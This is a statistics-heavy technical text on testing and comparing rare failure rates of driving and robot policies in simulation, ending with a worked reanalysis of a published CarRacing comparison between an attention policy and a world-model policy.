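The calculation that Liu, Chen and Zhang use also applies to scenario samplers. If every policy runs in every scenario, the shared proposal with the smallest total variance is proportional to p₀(x) times the square root of the number of policies that fail in x. If all the policies fail in the same scenarios, this is the ideal proposal for any one of them, and the number of scenarios needn't grow with K. If their failures are entirely separate, only a share of the draws is useful for each policy. Suppose each policy has a proposal that makes it fail in half the draws. Estimating one policy's failure rate to a 1%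 relative error then takes 10,000 scenarios from its own proposal. For ten policies with separate failures, the same precision takes 190,000 scenarios from an equal mixture of their proposals. Running all ten policies in each scenario takes 1.9 million rollouts, compared with 100,000 for ten separate tests.

Sharing a sampler therefore makes most sense for closely related policies, such as successive versions of one driving system. A tester who isn't sure how closely the policies are related can start with a short search for each one. *Multiple-policy Evaluation via Density Estimation* (2024) similarly builds its shared distribution from coarse estimates of which states each policy visits. The number of samples needed for those estimates grows only as 1/ε, where ε is the target error, so they add little to the total when ε is small.

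## Deciding whether two failure rates differ

Even policies that fail equally often will rarely get equal estimates, so a tester has to judge whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. For example, two simulated car-racing policies had estimated failure rates of 2.5 and 0.95 per 100,000 scenarios, a ratio of 2.6. Whether a test can show that their true rates differ depends on how many failures it observes and on whether both policies faced the same scenarios.

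### Comparing two separate tests

In an unpaired comparison, each policy gets its own n scenarios, drawn independently. The variances of the two estimates then add up, so the difference between them has variance

[pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)]/n ≈ (pA + pB)/n.

For rare failures, the ratio of the rates is usually easier to interpret than the difference. Its logarithm has a nearly symmetrical error, which makes it convenient for building an interval. A small error in the logarithm of an estimate equals the estimate's relative error, which for naive Monte Carlo is one over the square root of the number of failures. If A fails kA times and B fails kB times, the log ratio therefore has a standard error of

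√(1/kA + 1/kB).

With two million rollouts each, the example policies would fail about 50 and 19 times. The standard error of the log ratio is √(1/50 + 1/19) = 0.27. Dividing and multiplying the ratio of the failure rates by exp(1.96 × 0.27) gives a 95% interval of 1.6 to 4.5. The interval excludes 1, so the test shows that A fails more often, but the size of the gap remains quite uncertain.

The same interval works for importance sampling or splitting, with each estimate's squared relative error in place of 1/k. If one policy's true failure rate is 1.5 times the other's, two independent estimates with relative errors of 10% give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

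To plan a naive test, the tester can use

n = 7.85 × (pA + pB)/(pA − pB)²

rollouts per policy. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which allows a 5% chance of declaring a difference between equal policies and gives an 80% chance of detecting the real one. The example policies need 1.13 million rollouts each. In the table, the safer policy fails once in 100,000 scenarios.

| True ratio of the rates | Expected failures, worse policy | Expected failures, safer policy | Rollouts per policy |
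|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 8 | 0.8 million |
| 2 | 47 | 24 | 2.4 million |
| 1.5 | 118 | 78 | 7.8 million |
| 1.2 | 518 | 432 | 43 million |
| 1.1 | 1,813 | 1,648 | 165 million |

As with a single estimate, rates ten times lower would take ten times as many rollouts.

Overlapping confidence intervals are a poor test of whether two policies' failure rates differ, because the intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. Suppose two policies fail 42 and 24 times in equal numbers of rollouts. Their 95% intervals, roughly 29 to 55 and 14 to 34, overlap. But if the policies had the same failure rate, each of the 66 failures would be equally likely to come from either policy, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time.

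### Running both policies in the same scenarios

A paired test runs both policies in every scenario. Let pAB be the probability that both fail in the same scenario. In each scenario, score a failure as 1 and a pass as 0, and subtract B's result from A's. The outcome is 1 with probability pA − pAB, −1 with probability pB − pAB, and otherwise 0. Its average is pA − pB. Its square is 1 whenever exactly one policy fails, so the average of the square is pA + pB − 2pAB. Subtracting the squared average and dividing by n gives the variance of the estimated difference:

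(pA + pB − 2pAB − (pA − pB)²)/n.

This is lower than the unpaired variance by 2(pAB − pA pB)/n, or 2/n times the covariance between the policies' results. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) gives the same rule for outcomes of any kind. For rare failures, pA pB is negligible, and pairing removes a share of about 2pAB/(pA + pB) of the variance. Pairing therefore helps only to the extent that the policies fail in the same scenarios. The millions of scenarios that both policies pass contribute almost nothing to this reduction.

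For the example rates, overlap has the following effect.

| Share of B's failures in which A also fails | Standard error of the difference with a million scenarios, per 100,000 | Variance saved | Scenarios for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0% | 1.13 million |
| Half | 0.50 | 28% | 820,000 |
| All | 0.39 | 55% | 510,000 |

The saving can't exceed 55% here because A fails much more often than B, so B succeeds in most of the scenarios where A fails. The saving can be far larger for successive versions of one policy. Suppose a policy fails once in 100,000 scenarios, and an update fixes a tenth of those failures without introducing new ones. Detecting the improvement takes about 150 million scenarios per version with separate tests, but about 8 million with a paired test.

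Sharma notes that pairing increases the variance if the two outcomes are negatively correlated. For rare failures the increase is very small, because the covariance can't fall below −pA pB. In the example, a covariance at that bound would increase the variance by about one part in 70,000.

Strongly correlated safety scores don't guarantee overlapping failures. Suppose two policies' scores follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.9, and each policy fails once in 100,000 scenarios. Pairing removes 90% of the variance when the tester compares average scores. But only about 30% of one policy's failures are also failures of the other, so pairing removes only about 30% of the variance when the tester compares failure rates. The large gains researchers report for averages therefore don't carry over. In Sharma's example, an economic simulation with 22 shared seeds, pairing narrowed the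 95% interval for a policy's effect on wealth inequality from (−0.097, 0.018) to (−0.052, −0.027). Those outcomes had correlations between 0.68 and 0.99.

In a simulator that draws random numbers during the run, pairing also requires giving both policies the same draws, a technique called common random numbers. Sharing one seed may not achieve this. If policy A's driving causes a nearby car to make one extra random decision, every later draw from the same stream shifts by one place, so the rest of the traffic gets different numbers. Giving each vehicle and each purpose its own stream prevents this. *DC-Ada* (Alqithami, 2026) used common random numbers to choose between candidate settings for teams of simulated robots, and found that they contributed to the method's gains in a mapping task.

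### Counting the scenarios where the policies disagree

With few failures, an exact test is safer than a formula based on the normal distribution. The exact form of McNemar's test uses only the discordant scenarios, those in which one policy fails and the other doesn't. Let b be the number in which only A fails and c the number in which only B fails. If the failure rates are equal, each discordant scenario is equally likely to be a failure of A or of B. The two-sided p-value is twice the probability of getting at least as many heads as the larger of b and c in b + c fair coin tosses.

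A paired test needs at least six discordant scenarios to reach p < 0.05, however many scenarios the policies run. If all the discordant scenarios favor the same policy, five give p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.063 and six give 0.031. If one favors the other policy, the split has to be at least 8 to 1, and if two do, at least 10 to 2.

In the example with full overlap, only A has discordant failures, at a rate of 1.55 per 100,000 scenarios. A run of 510,000 scenarios produces about eight on average and has about an 80% chance of producing at least six, which agrees with the planning formula.

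When both policies are tested on scenarios from a shared proposal distribution, comparing raw failure counts can be badly misleading. Suppose the proposal makes A's failures 100 times as frequent as in the base distribution and B's only ten times as frequent. In the sample, only A fails in 100 scenarios, each with an importance weight of 0.01, and only B fails in ten, each with a weight of 0.1. Both sets of weights add up to 1, so the estimated failure rates are equal, but McNemar's test on the raw counts would give a p-value far below one in a billion.

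The weighted version adds up the weights on each side and divides the difference by its estimated standard error:

z = (sum of weights where only A fails − sum where only B fails)/√(sum of all squared weights in discordant scenarios).

If every weight is equal, this reduces to (b − c)/√(b + c), the usual approximation to McNemar's test for large counts. The z-test is unreliable when the counts are small or a few weights dominate. For example, if only one policy fails in each of four equally weighted scenarios, and it is the same policy each time, z = 2 implies p < 0.05, but the exact p-value is 0.125. The shared proposal must also cover both policies' failures, for example by mixing proposals fitted to each policy.

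A sampler built for a comparison should target discordant scenarios, in which exactly one policy fails, rather than failures in general. The ideal proposal is the base distribution restricted to these scenarios. If the example policies had no failures in common, this sampler would draw an A-only failure 72% of the time and a B-only failure 28% of the time, and a few dozen scenarios would be enough to tell the policies apart. Building it requires already knowing where the policies disagree, and it gives poor estimates of the individual rates. But it shows why repeatedly searching where both policies crash adds little to a comparison.

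### When each policy has its own adaptive sampler

Adaptive splitting, neural bridge sampling and similar methods steer sampling towards the failures of one policy, so two policies tested this way end up in different scenarios. Their results then can't be paired scenario by scenario, and the standard error from a single run is hard to trust.

The whole run is therefore the right unit of comparison. The tester repeats it from scratch several times for each policy and compares the two groups of estimates. The standard error of the difference in means is √(sA²/R + sB²/R), where R is the number of runs per policy and sA and sB are the standard deviations between runs. It is best to average each policy's raw estimates before taking the logarithm of the ratio, because taking the logarithm of an unbiased estimate introduces bias.

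If estimates from single runs vary by 30%, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two failure rates extends by a factor of about 2.0 in each direction with three runs per policy, 1.5 with five and 1.3 with ten. A test that uses only the order of the estimates needs at least four runs per policy, because with three, all of one policy's estimates will exceed all of the other's, in either direction, one time in ten even if the rates are equal.

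Running each policy in the failing scenarios that the other policy's sampler found takes little compute and can reveal failure modes that every run of its own sampler missed. If policy A fails in many of the scenarios found for policy B, and A's own sampler never generated similar ones, A's estimated failure rate is probably too low.

### When the same scenario gives two results

Pairing assumes that a scenario and a seed fix everything except the policy, but in practice they often don't. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (*Beyond Infraction Scores*, November 2026) ran one combination of driving agent and scenario five times in CARLA with the same traffic seed, twice from a byte-identical command. The runs produced two different outcomes, with driving scores (the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions) of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after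 which the physics engine diverged.

In that case, a paired test of whether the car collides at all would have remained valid, but one based on what happened after the first impact would not. Other sources of randomness act before the first impact. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that pedestrians in CARLA move at random even with the same seed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists concurrency, varying computation times in neural-network controllers and message delays among the causes. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues, who found that about a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially affected.

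This noise reduces the benefit of pairing, but McNemar's test remains valid provided the scenarios are independent and the noise doesn't favour one policy. Suppose a policy fails half the time in certain dangerous scenarios and never in others. If the tester runs it twice with the same seeds, only half of the failures in one set of runs recur in the other, so pairing reduces the variance by only 50% even when a policy is compared with itself. Running one policy twice is a good check before any paired comparison, because every discordant scenario then comes from the simulator or from randomness inside the policy.

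Rerunning only the failures, and discarding those that don't recur, is a mistake. In the same example it would halve the estimated failure rate, because a rerun can change a failure to a pass but the passes are never rerun. It would also favour the policy whose failures recur less often.

Bulat and colleagues abandoned exact pairing and treated each CARLA run as an independent draw. They ran each scenario with several seeds and estimated uncertainty with bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the observed runs. NVIDIA's Isaac Sim was exactly repeatable in their setup, so its repeated runs varied only because of the robot's policy.

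### Eighteen collisions against twenty-nine

The results of another paper from November 2026 are less decisive than they look because they rest on few collisions. In *MOVER*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a driving planner on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives. The test was open-loop, meaning that they compared each planned path with the recording and the plan had no effect on the traffic. They checked 5,119 moments for collisions one, two and three seconds ahead, making 15,357 checks in all. Their planner had 18 collisions, and a matched version without its main new component had 29.

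That is a 38% reduction, but an exact binomial test gives p = 0.14. Against a second control with 31 collisions, p is 0.09. Li and colleagues say the counts are too small to be conclusive. They add that these p-values are optimistic because the test assumes the checks are independent. The same planned path can collide at both two and three seconds, and neighbouring moments come from the same drive. Counting each moment once, at three seconds, leaves 14 collisions against 23 and a p-value of about 0.19.

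Both planners faced the same moments, so a paired test was possible, but the published totals aren't enough to calculate its result. If the two planners had no collisions in common, McNemar's test would give the same 0.14. If all 18 of the new planner's collisions were also among the other's 29, only the other planner would have had the remaining 11, and p would be 0.001. With at least 11 shared collisions, p would be below 0.05. These p-values still treat the checks as independent. A paper that compares two policies on the same scenarios should therefore report the number of scenarios in which each policy failed and the other didn't, as well as the totals.

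Li and colleagues also tested the new method in closed-loop driving, where the car's actions affect what happens next, with three training runs of each method. The new method had the better driving score in all three pairs, but the lowest p-value a sign test can give with three pairs is 0.25. The 95% interval for the gain was −0.47 to 1.67 points. Repeated training matters for judging whether a method tends to produce safer policies, whereas a company choosing between two finished policies needs to test them in more scenarios.

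### Stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient

The planning formula requires a guess at both failure rates, and a bad guess wastes rollouts or leaves the test inconclusive. Checking the results after every batch and stopping once p falls below 0.05 is not a valid alternative, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. With ten equally spaced checks, two equally safe policies have about a 19% chance of appearing different at some point.

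A sequential test sets a stricter rule for stopping to keep the total chance of a false alarm at the chosen level. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed one called STEP for robots whose trials end in success or failure. STEP's stopping rule is computed before the first trial. The tester sets a maximum number of trials, and STEP spreads the permitted false-alarm probability evenly over them. For each trial number, an optimiser then finds as many combinations of success counts as possible at which the test may stop without exceeding the allotted probability, whatever success rate the two policies share.

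The table compares STEP with two earlier sequential tests on three simulated manipulation tasks. Each test allowed at most 500 trials per policy and a 1% chance of a false alarm.

| Task | Success rates | Trials per policy, STEP | Trials, Lai's test | Trials, earlier anytime-valid test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon on towel | 8.4% and 38.6% | 36 | 36 | 33 |
| Eggplant in basket | 40.0% and 56.4% | 131 | 125 | 192 |
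| Stack cube | 0% and 3.0% | 225 | 417 | 329 |

STEP's advantage was largest in the last task, which was the closest to a rare-event problem. But 225 trials at a 3% success rate contain about seven successes. If two policies failed at rates of 0 and 3 per 100,000, it would take about 225,000 rollouts of each to see as many failures. A sequential test can stop soon after enough failures have occurred, but it doesn't make failures more frequent. STEP would also become impractical at that scale, because the number of possible pairs of counts grows from about 250,000 after 500 trials to about 50 billion after 225,000.

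For rare failures, it is simpler to apply a sequential test to the discordant scenarios alone. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes tests for comparing event rates that need only the events themselves. A basic version for paired policies tracks the evidence

E = 2^(b + c) × b! × c!/(b + c + 1)!.

E is the probability of the observed sequence of discordant scenarios, averaged over every possible split of failures between the policies, divided by the probability of that sequence if a fair coin decided which policy failed. If the policies are equally safe, E behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with 1, and it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check E after every scenario and stop when it reaches 20.

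A test that can be stopped at any time needs a few more discordant scenarios than the fixed test. If the same policy fails in all of them, E reaches 20 after eight, while the fixed test needs six. If the other policy fails in one, E needs a split of 11 to 1, while the fixed test needs 8 to 1. In the example with full overlap, finding eight discordant scenarios takes about 520,000 scenarios on average, close to the fixed plan. But if A's failure rate were 25 per 100,000, the test would end after about 33,000. When runs finish on many machines at different times, the tester should process them in order of scenario number, because runs that crash end early and would otherwise be over-represented at the first checks.

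In 2026 an overlapping team extended sequential testing to scores with partial credit. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, call their method N-SCORE. It starts with evidence of 1 and, after each trial, multiplies it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the two policies' scores between 0 and 1, and ξ is a bet between 0 and 1 that the method sets from earlier trials. The test declares policy 1 better when the evidence reaches 20, for a 5% false-alarm rate. On five simulated robot tasks, N-SCORE used 598 trials in total with partial credit, while STEP used 1,280 with success or failure alone and the fixed plan called for 2,000. On five tasks with real robots, the totals were 286, 376 and 500. Neither method could separate the policies in every task.

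That saving doesn't transfer to crash rates, because N-SCORE compares average scores. If the score is 1 for a safe run and 0 for a failure, trials with the same result for both policies leave the evidence unchanged. A trial where the results differ can at most double the evidence, so reaching 20 takes at least five such trials. Betting the maximum every time is risky, because a single result favoring the other policy would permanently reduce the evidence to zero.

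Importance weights are also hard to use in this scheme. The method requires scores between 0 and 1, so the tester must divide each weighted failure by the largest possible weight. Suppose the largest weight is 2, as in an equal mixture with the base distribution, and a typical failure has a weight of 0.00004. Each discordant failure then multiplies the evidence by at most 1.00002, so it takes about 150,000 of them for the evidence to reach 20. STEP and N-SCORE also assume independent trials from an unchanging distribution, so they can't use scenarios from a sampler that is still adapting.

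### Many policies and many thresholds

Ten candidate policies form 45 pairs. If all ten are equally safe and the tester compares every pair at the 5% level, about two pairs will appear different by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of comparisons, so each p-value must be below 0.05/45, or about 0.0011. Snyder and colleagues used this correction to rank four robot policies with N-SCORE.

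The correction raises the number of discordant scenarios needed, all going the same way, from six for a single comparison to only 11 for each pair of policies. If the tester only wants to know which of nine candidates beat the current policy, nine such scenarios are enough. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never less powerful. It holds the smallest p-value to the fully corrected limit, divides the significance level by one fewer for each p-value after that, and stops at the first that exceeds its limit.

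Correcting the p-values doesn't remove the bias in the estimated failure rate of the policy that looks safest. Among ten equally safe policies whose estimates have independent relative errors of 10%, the lowest estimate will be about 15% too low on average. With relative errors of 30%, it will be too low by almost half. The tester needs to run the chosen policy on fresh scenarios to get an estimate without this bias.

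Comparing two failure curves at every threshold and reporting the most striking gap also amounts to running many tests. These tests aren't independent, because they share many failures. For a rare failure, the correlation between a policy's failure counts at two thresholds is √(p₁/p₂), where p₁ is the smaller failure probability and p₂ the larger. The correlation is 0.95 if the probabilities differ by 10% and 0.32 if they differ by a factor of ten. A Bonferroni correction over a hundred closely spaced thresholds would therefore be much too strict.

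The simplest solution is to choose one threshold before the test. If the whole curve matters, the tester can use a paired permutation test instead. The tester swaps the two policies' scores in a random half of the scenarios, recomputes the curves and records the largest standardised gap at any threshold. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the maximum gap tends to be when the policies don't differ. An observed gap above 95% of those maxima is significant, even though the tester checked every threshold. Excluding thresholds with only a handful of discordant scenarios helps, because the standardised gap is erratic there.

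Standard confidence bands for whole distribution curves are too wide to be useful here. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a band that contains the entire true curve with 95% confidence, but with a million rollouts its half-width is 136 per 100,000, more than 50 times the larger failure rate in the example.

### Reusing one scenario set

All these tests assume that the policies were finished before anyone saw the test scenarios. Developers often break this assumption by keeping a fixed set of scenarios, running each new version on it, and fixing the failures.

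Suppose a policy fails in 2 of every 100,000 scenarios, including about 20 in a fixed test set of a million. The developers patch those 20 cases and change nothing else about the policy's behaviour. The new version passes the entire set, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 failures per 100,000. A paired test on the same set gives 20 discordant scenarios, all in favour of the new version, and a p-value of about 2 in a million. On new scenarios, however, the new version still fails at almost the old rate, which is nearly seven times the upper bound.

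Selecting the best of many versions can similarly make a failure count too low, even without any patching. If a team tries 100 versions with the same true failure rate and unrelated failures, each expected to fail 20 times on the set, the best will probably show only about ten failures. In the MOVER experiments, Li and colleagues tried four values of one setting on the same nuScenes moments and got 26, 21, 18 and 23 collisions. They compared the best result, 18, with the controls. If those results guided the choice of setting, that count is probably a little too low.

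Recorded drives provide a limited supply of test scenarios, but a simulator with an explicit base distribution can generate more using only computing time. Developers can keep every known failure in a regression set to check that old bugs stay fixed, and exclude that set when estimating the failure rate. For each formal comparison, someone outside the development team can draw new scenarios with a new seed after both policies are final. Once the developers have studied the failures in those scenarios, the scenarios become development data too.

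## A worked comparison of two car-racing policies

The two car-racing policies in the earlier examples come from an experiment that Sinha and colleagues published in 2020. The policies had nearly the same average score. Sinha and colleagues used neural bridge sampling to estimate how often each failed badly, and concluded that one was clearly safer. Their paper contains enough numbers to check that conclusion.

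### The track and the score

CarRacing is a simple simulator with one car and no traffic. The policy receives a small top-down picture of the car and the road, and controls steering, acceleration and braking. According to the Farama Foundation's *Car Racing* documentation, the tiles that make up the road are worth 1,000 points in total and each frame subtracts 0.1 points, so a car that visits every tile in 732 frames scores 926.8. A car that strays far off the track loses 100 points and the run ends. Researchers usually consider the task solved when a policy averages more than 900 over 100 runs.

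Sinha and colleagues used the total reward as the safety score and set the failure threshold at 150. A run normally stops after 1,000 frames, which reduce the reward by 100 points, so a car still going at the limit fails only if it has visited a quarter of the tiles or fewer. A car that drives out of bounds can fail after visiting up to about a third of them. A failure therefore means that the car lost the road early in the lap and never properly recovered.

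To make a track, the simulator places 12 checkpoints around a centre, one in each 30-degree sector, and the road bends from each checkpoint to the next. The simulator draws each checkpoint's angle uniformly from its sector and its distance from the centre uniformly between R/3 and R, where R is a constant. Each track therefore uses 24 random numbers. Because all 24 distributions are uniform, all settings of these numbers are equally likely, and a policy's failure probability is essentially the share of settings on which it fails.

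Tang's *car racing*, a modified copy of the simulator, does two things that Sinha and colleagues' description doesn't mention. It overwrites the first and last checkpoints with fixed positions, so only 20 of the 24 numbers shape the road. It also discards any track whose ends don't meet and draws another. The four unused numbers are harmless, but a sampler that sets these numbers itself needs a rule for tracks that don't close, and that rule affects which failure probability it estimates.

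### Two ways of reading the picture

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built the world-model policy from three parts. One network compresses each picture into 32 numbers. A second, recurrent network learns to predict the next 32 from the current ones and the car's actions, which gives it a memory of how the scene is changing. They trained both networks on 10,000 runs of random driving, without reward information. The third part, a controller with just 867 parameters, turns the compressed picture and the memory into actions.

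The attention policy comes from *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020). It cuts the picture into 529 overlapping patches, ranks them by importance, and passes the positions of the top ten, but not their contents, to a small recurrent controller. The policy has 3,667 parameters, compared with nearly 5 million for the world-model policy. An evolutionary algorithm tuned the controller in both policies by trying many variants and moving towards the ones that scored best.

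Sinha and colleagues downloaded one trained copy of each policy and ran naive Monte Carlo to get reference values. The ± figures are standard deviations between runs.

| | Attention policy | World-model policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, 100 runs (original papers) | 914 ± 15 | 906 ± 21 |
| Average score, 2 million runs | 903 ± 49 | 899 ± 46 |
| Failures per 100,000 runs | about 2.5 | about 0.95 |

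The spread is two to three times larger in the long test than in the short ones. One would expect this if an occasional run loses hundreds of points, since a sample of 100 runs can easily include very few such runs or none.

The 4-point gap between the long-run averages is small, but it is far larger than its standard error, which is about 0.05 points with 2 million runs per policy. A tester who ranked the policies by average score would therefore almost certainly choose the attention policy, although it fails about 2.6 times as often. The attention policy even averages above the 900-point threshold in the long test, while the world-model policy falls one point short.

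### What the four samplers achieved

Neural bridge sampling needs the gradient of the safety score, which can't be computed directly in CarRacing because the simulator renders an image at every step. Sinha and colleagues therefore used the gradient of a Gaussian-process surrogate, which they fitted to the latest 1,000 rollouts and refitted after every 8,000 rollouts.

A thousand points are very few for a 24-dimensional space, so the gradients were probably crude. Crude gradients shouldn't bias the sampler in the long run, because it still accepts or rejects each move using the real simulator. But they slow its exploration, and it took only eight steps per stage.

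One run of the full method used 91,000 rollouts for the attention policy and 101,000 for the world-model policy. Sinha and colleagues repeated each method ten times with about the same number of rollouts. The table gives the relative variance of the estimates, so 0.25 would mean a typical error of 50%. The first row is the theoretical value, (1 − p)/(Np), which isn't in their paper.

| Method | Attention policy | World-model policy |
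|---|---|---|
| Naive Monte Carlo, expected | 0.44 | 1.04 |
| Naive Monte Carlo, measured | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| Adaptive splitting | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Bridge sampling without flow | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Full neural bridge sampling | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Splitting did badly. With perfect mixing, its relative variance would have been about 0.013 for both policies, but the measured values were 60 to 80 times as large. Bridge sampling without the normalizing flow was hardly better, even though it used the surrogate's gradients. Most of the improvement came from adding the flow.

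The full method's variance was 4.8 times lower than the measured naive variance for the attention policy and 7.8 times lower for the world-model policy. The first gain is doubtful. Naive Monte Carlo's theoretical variance on the attention policy is 0.44, and ten trials would produce a figure as high as the measured 1.09 only once or twice in a hundred attempts. Compared with the theoretical values, the gain is only about twofold for the attention policy and 8.6-fold for the world-model policy. The full method's variances also come from just ten trials, so the true values could be half or three times as large, and even the twofold gain is uncertain.

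These figures measure only how much the estimates varied, not whether they were right on average. On the other test problems, Sinha and colleagues could compare the estimates with accurate reference values, but they considered the CarRacing reference too uncertain for that. If all ten runs had missed the same group of failing tracks, the table wouldn't show it.

A peer reviewer of the paper by Sinha and colleagues had a more basic worry, about whether the sampler is valid. The penalty that pushes the sampler towards failures has a kink at the failure threshold, and the reviewer argued that this violates the conditions for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, adding, "Please don't deploy this algorithm on any safety critical procedures." The meta-reviewer asked for evidence of validity, by proof or experiment. Sinha and colleagues reply in the appendix that the sampler lands exactly on the kink with probability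 zero, and that the accept-or-reject step still gives the right distribution in the long run. This seems correct, because each push depends only on the current scenario and every move can be run backwards. The sampler's small errors on the synthetic problem, where the exact answer is known, also suggest that it works. The same reviewer asked for more reference samples. That request is harder to dismiss for CarRacing, which had 2 million per policy, while other problems had 50 million.

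### Two failure modes against one

Sinha and colleagues also looked at which tracks caused the failures. They reduced the 24 numbers describing each failing track to two using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. When plotted, the attention policy's failures formed two groups and the world-model policy's formed one. The main directions involved large differences in radius and angle between neighbouring checkpoints, which presumably produce awkward bends.

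The plots include every run that scored 225 or less, so some of these runs wouldn't count as failures at a threshold of 150. A two-dimensional plot of a 24-dimensional space can also make separate groups look like one. The plots are reasonable evidence that the policies fail on different kinds of track, but weaker evidence for the exact number of failure modes.

The attention policy's estimates varied more, although its failures are more common and should have been easier to measure. Its two failure modes might explain this, since the estimates would vary if each run sampled the modes in different proportions. With ten trials, the difference in variance could also be due to chance. A sampler that missed one mode entirely would underestimate the attention policy's failure rate, so this error can't explain why that policy's estimated rate was higher.

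### Is the world-model policy really safer?

The following calculations use the numbers published by Sinha and colleagues but don't appear in their paper. The simplest evidence comes from the reference runs, where rates of 2.5 and 0.95 per 100,000 over 2 million runs correspond to about 50 and 19 failures. (The 2 million must be per policy, because 0.95 per 100,000 over a million runs would be 9.5 failures, which isn't a whole number.) If both policies failed equally often, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 19 would occur about once in 4,000 tests. This is good evidence that the world-model copy fails less often at this threshold, and it doesn't depend on a specialized sampler.

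Neural bridge sampling gives a less clear answer unless repeated. The table uses the log-ratio formula from the section on statistical tests, and its bridge sampling rows assume that the estimates centre on the reference rates.

| Evidence | Rollouts, both policies | Gap in standard errors | 95% interval for the ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference runs | 4 million | 3.6 | 1.6 to 4.5 |
| One bridge-sampling run per policy | 192,000 | 1.6 | 0.8 to 8.4 |
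| Ten bridge-sampling runs per policy | 1.92 million | 5.2 | 1.8 to 3.8 |
| Naive Monte Carlo, same rollouts as the ten runs | 1.92 million | 2.5 | 1.2 to 5.6 |

A tester who ran the sampler once per policy would have only about a 37% chance of a significant result, and would rank the policies in the wrong order about 5% of the time. Sinha and colleagues' claim that neural bridge sampling "clearly shows" the world-model policy to be superior therefore holds for the ten runs together but not for a single run.

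The normal approximation behind these figures is rough, because single estimates are typically off by 48% for the attention policy and 35% for the world-model policy. Errors that large are lopsided, so the gap in standard errors changes if we use the difference between the rates instead of the logarithm of their ratio. The difference is 1.25 standard errors with one run per policy and 4.0 with ten. On either scale, ten runs per policy are enough to tell the policies apart, but one is not.

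Naive Monte Carlo needs about 1.1 million rollouts per policy, or about 2.3 million in total, for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Three bridge-sampling runs per policy would give about the same chance with 576,000 rollouts in total, if the tester already knew how much the runs vary. Nobody knows that in advance, so a more realistic minimum is four or five runs per policy, which takes 770,000 to 960,000 rollouts in total. Bridge sampling therefore reduces the computing by a factor of two or three, which is useful when a rollout takes up to a minute but is far below the 47-fold saving on the first rocket design.

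Sinha and colleagues say that naive Monte Carlo can't distinguish the policies below a score of 160. With the same amount of computation as their ten runs, it would have about a 70% chance of distinguishing them at the usual 5% significance level. Their claim is fair if one requires much stronger evidence, but it understates what the naive method could do.

### Why the ranking must reverse at a higher threshold

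At a threshold of 150, the world-model policy has the lower failure probability, but that can't be true at every threshold. A policy's average score depends on its whole failure curve, so if the world-model policy's curve were at or below the attention policy's everywhere, its average would be at least as high. Its average is 4 points lower, so the curves must cross somewhere above 150.

The averages don't show where in the range of scores the two policies differ. The attention policy may be better for someone who wants to avoid mediocre laps, and the world-model policy may be better for someone who cares only about avoiding disasters. The threshold of 150 is far down in the tail, but nothing about CarRacing makes it the natural definition of a disaster, since a score of 150 means a very bad lap, not a crash.

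### Other tracks and other pictures

Changing what the policies see can reverse the ranking much more sharply. Tang and colleagues tested both methods in modified versions of CarRacing without retraining them. They used the released world-model policy, probably the same copy that Sinha and colleagues later downloaded. The table gives average scores over 100 runs.

| Change to the picture | Attention policy | World-model policy |
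|---|---|---|
| None | 914 ± 15 | 901 ± 37 |
| Random shifts in road and grass colour | 866 ± 112 | 655 ± 353 |
| Red blob near the car | 898 ± 53 | 446 ± 299 |
| Black bars at the sides | 900 ± 35 | 166 ± 137 |

With black bars at the sides of the screen, the world-model policy's average score is barely above the failure threshold. If its scores were roughly normally distributed, it would fail in nearly half its runs, compared with about 1 in 100,000 without the bars. The bars don't hide the road or change the track. Tang and colleagues suggest that the world model's compressed code has to describe everything in the picture, including things that don't matter for driving, so an irrelevant change can mislead the controller.

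The attention policy also has weaknesses. When Tang and colleagues drew a fake lane beside the real one, the policy crossed over and drove on it. When they replaced the grass with random noise, its average score fell to −58. They acknowledge that the modifications in the table suit attention-based methods. Neither policy is safer in general, and the comparison by Sinha and colleagues covers only CarRacing tracks with ordinary layouts and graphics. It also can't show how either policy would drive a real car, since the simulator has no traffic or pedestrians.

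### Comparing policies and comparing training methods

Sinha and colleagues tested one trained copy of each policy, so their result doesn't establish that world models produce safer drivers than attention does. Training involves chance, and two copies produced by the same method can behave quite differently.

Later attempts to retrain the world-model policy produced very different scores. An independent reimplementation, described in a blog post also called *World Models*, scored 860 ± 120, with a spread nearly three times that of the copy that Sinha and colleagues tested. It did just as well, at 870 ± 120, when the recurrent network kept its random starting weights and never learned to predict anything. An undated retraining by flydexo, in *World Models*, averaged 915.9 on a newer version of CarRacing, after a naïve implementation had managed only about 600. The blog post attributes its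 shortfall to having less computing power, so the differences aren't purely luck, but they still show that the world-model method doesn't have a single score, let alone a single failure rate.

Running the same two trained copies a billion times would measure their failure rates almost perfectly, but it would not show how often another copy trained the same way would fail. Supporting a claim about the methods requires repeating the training.

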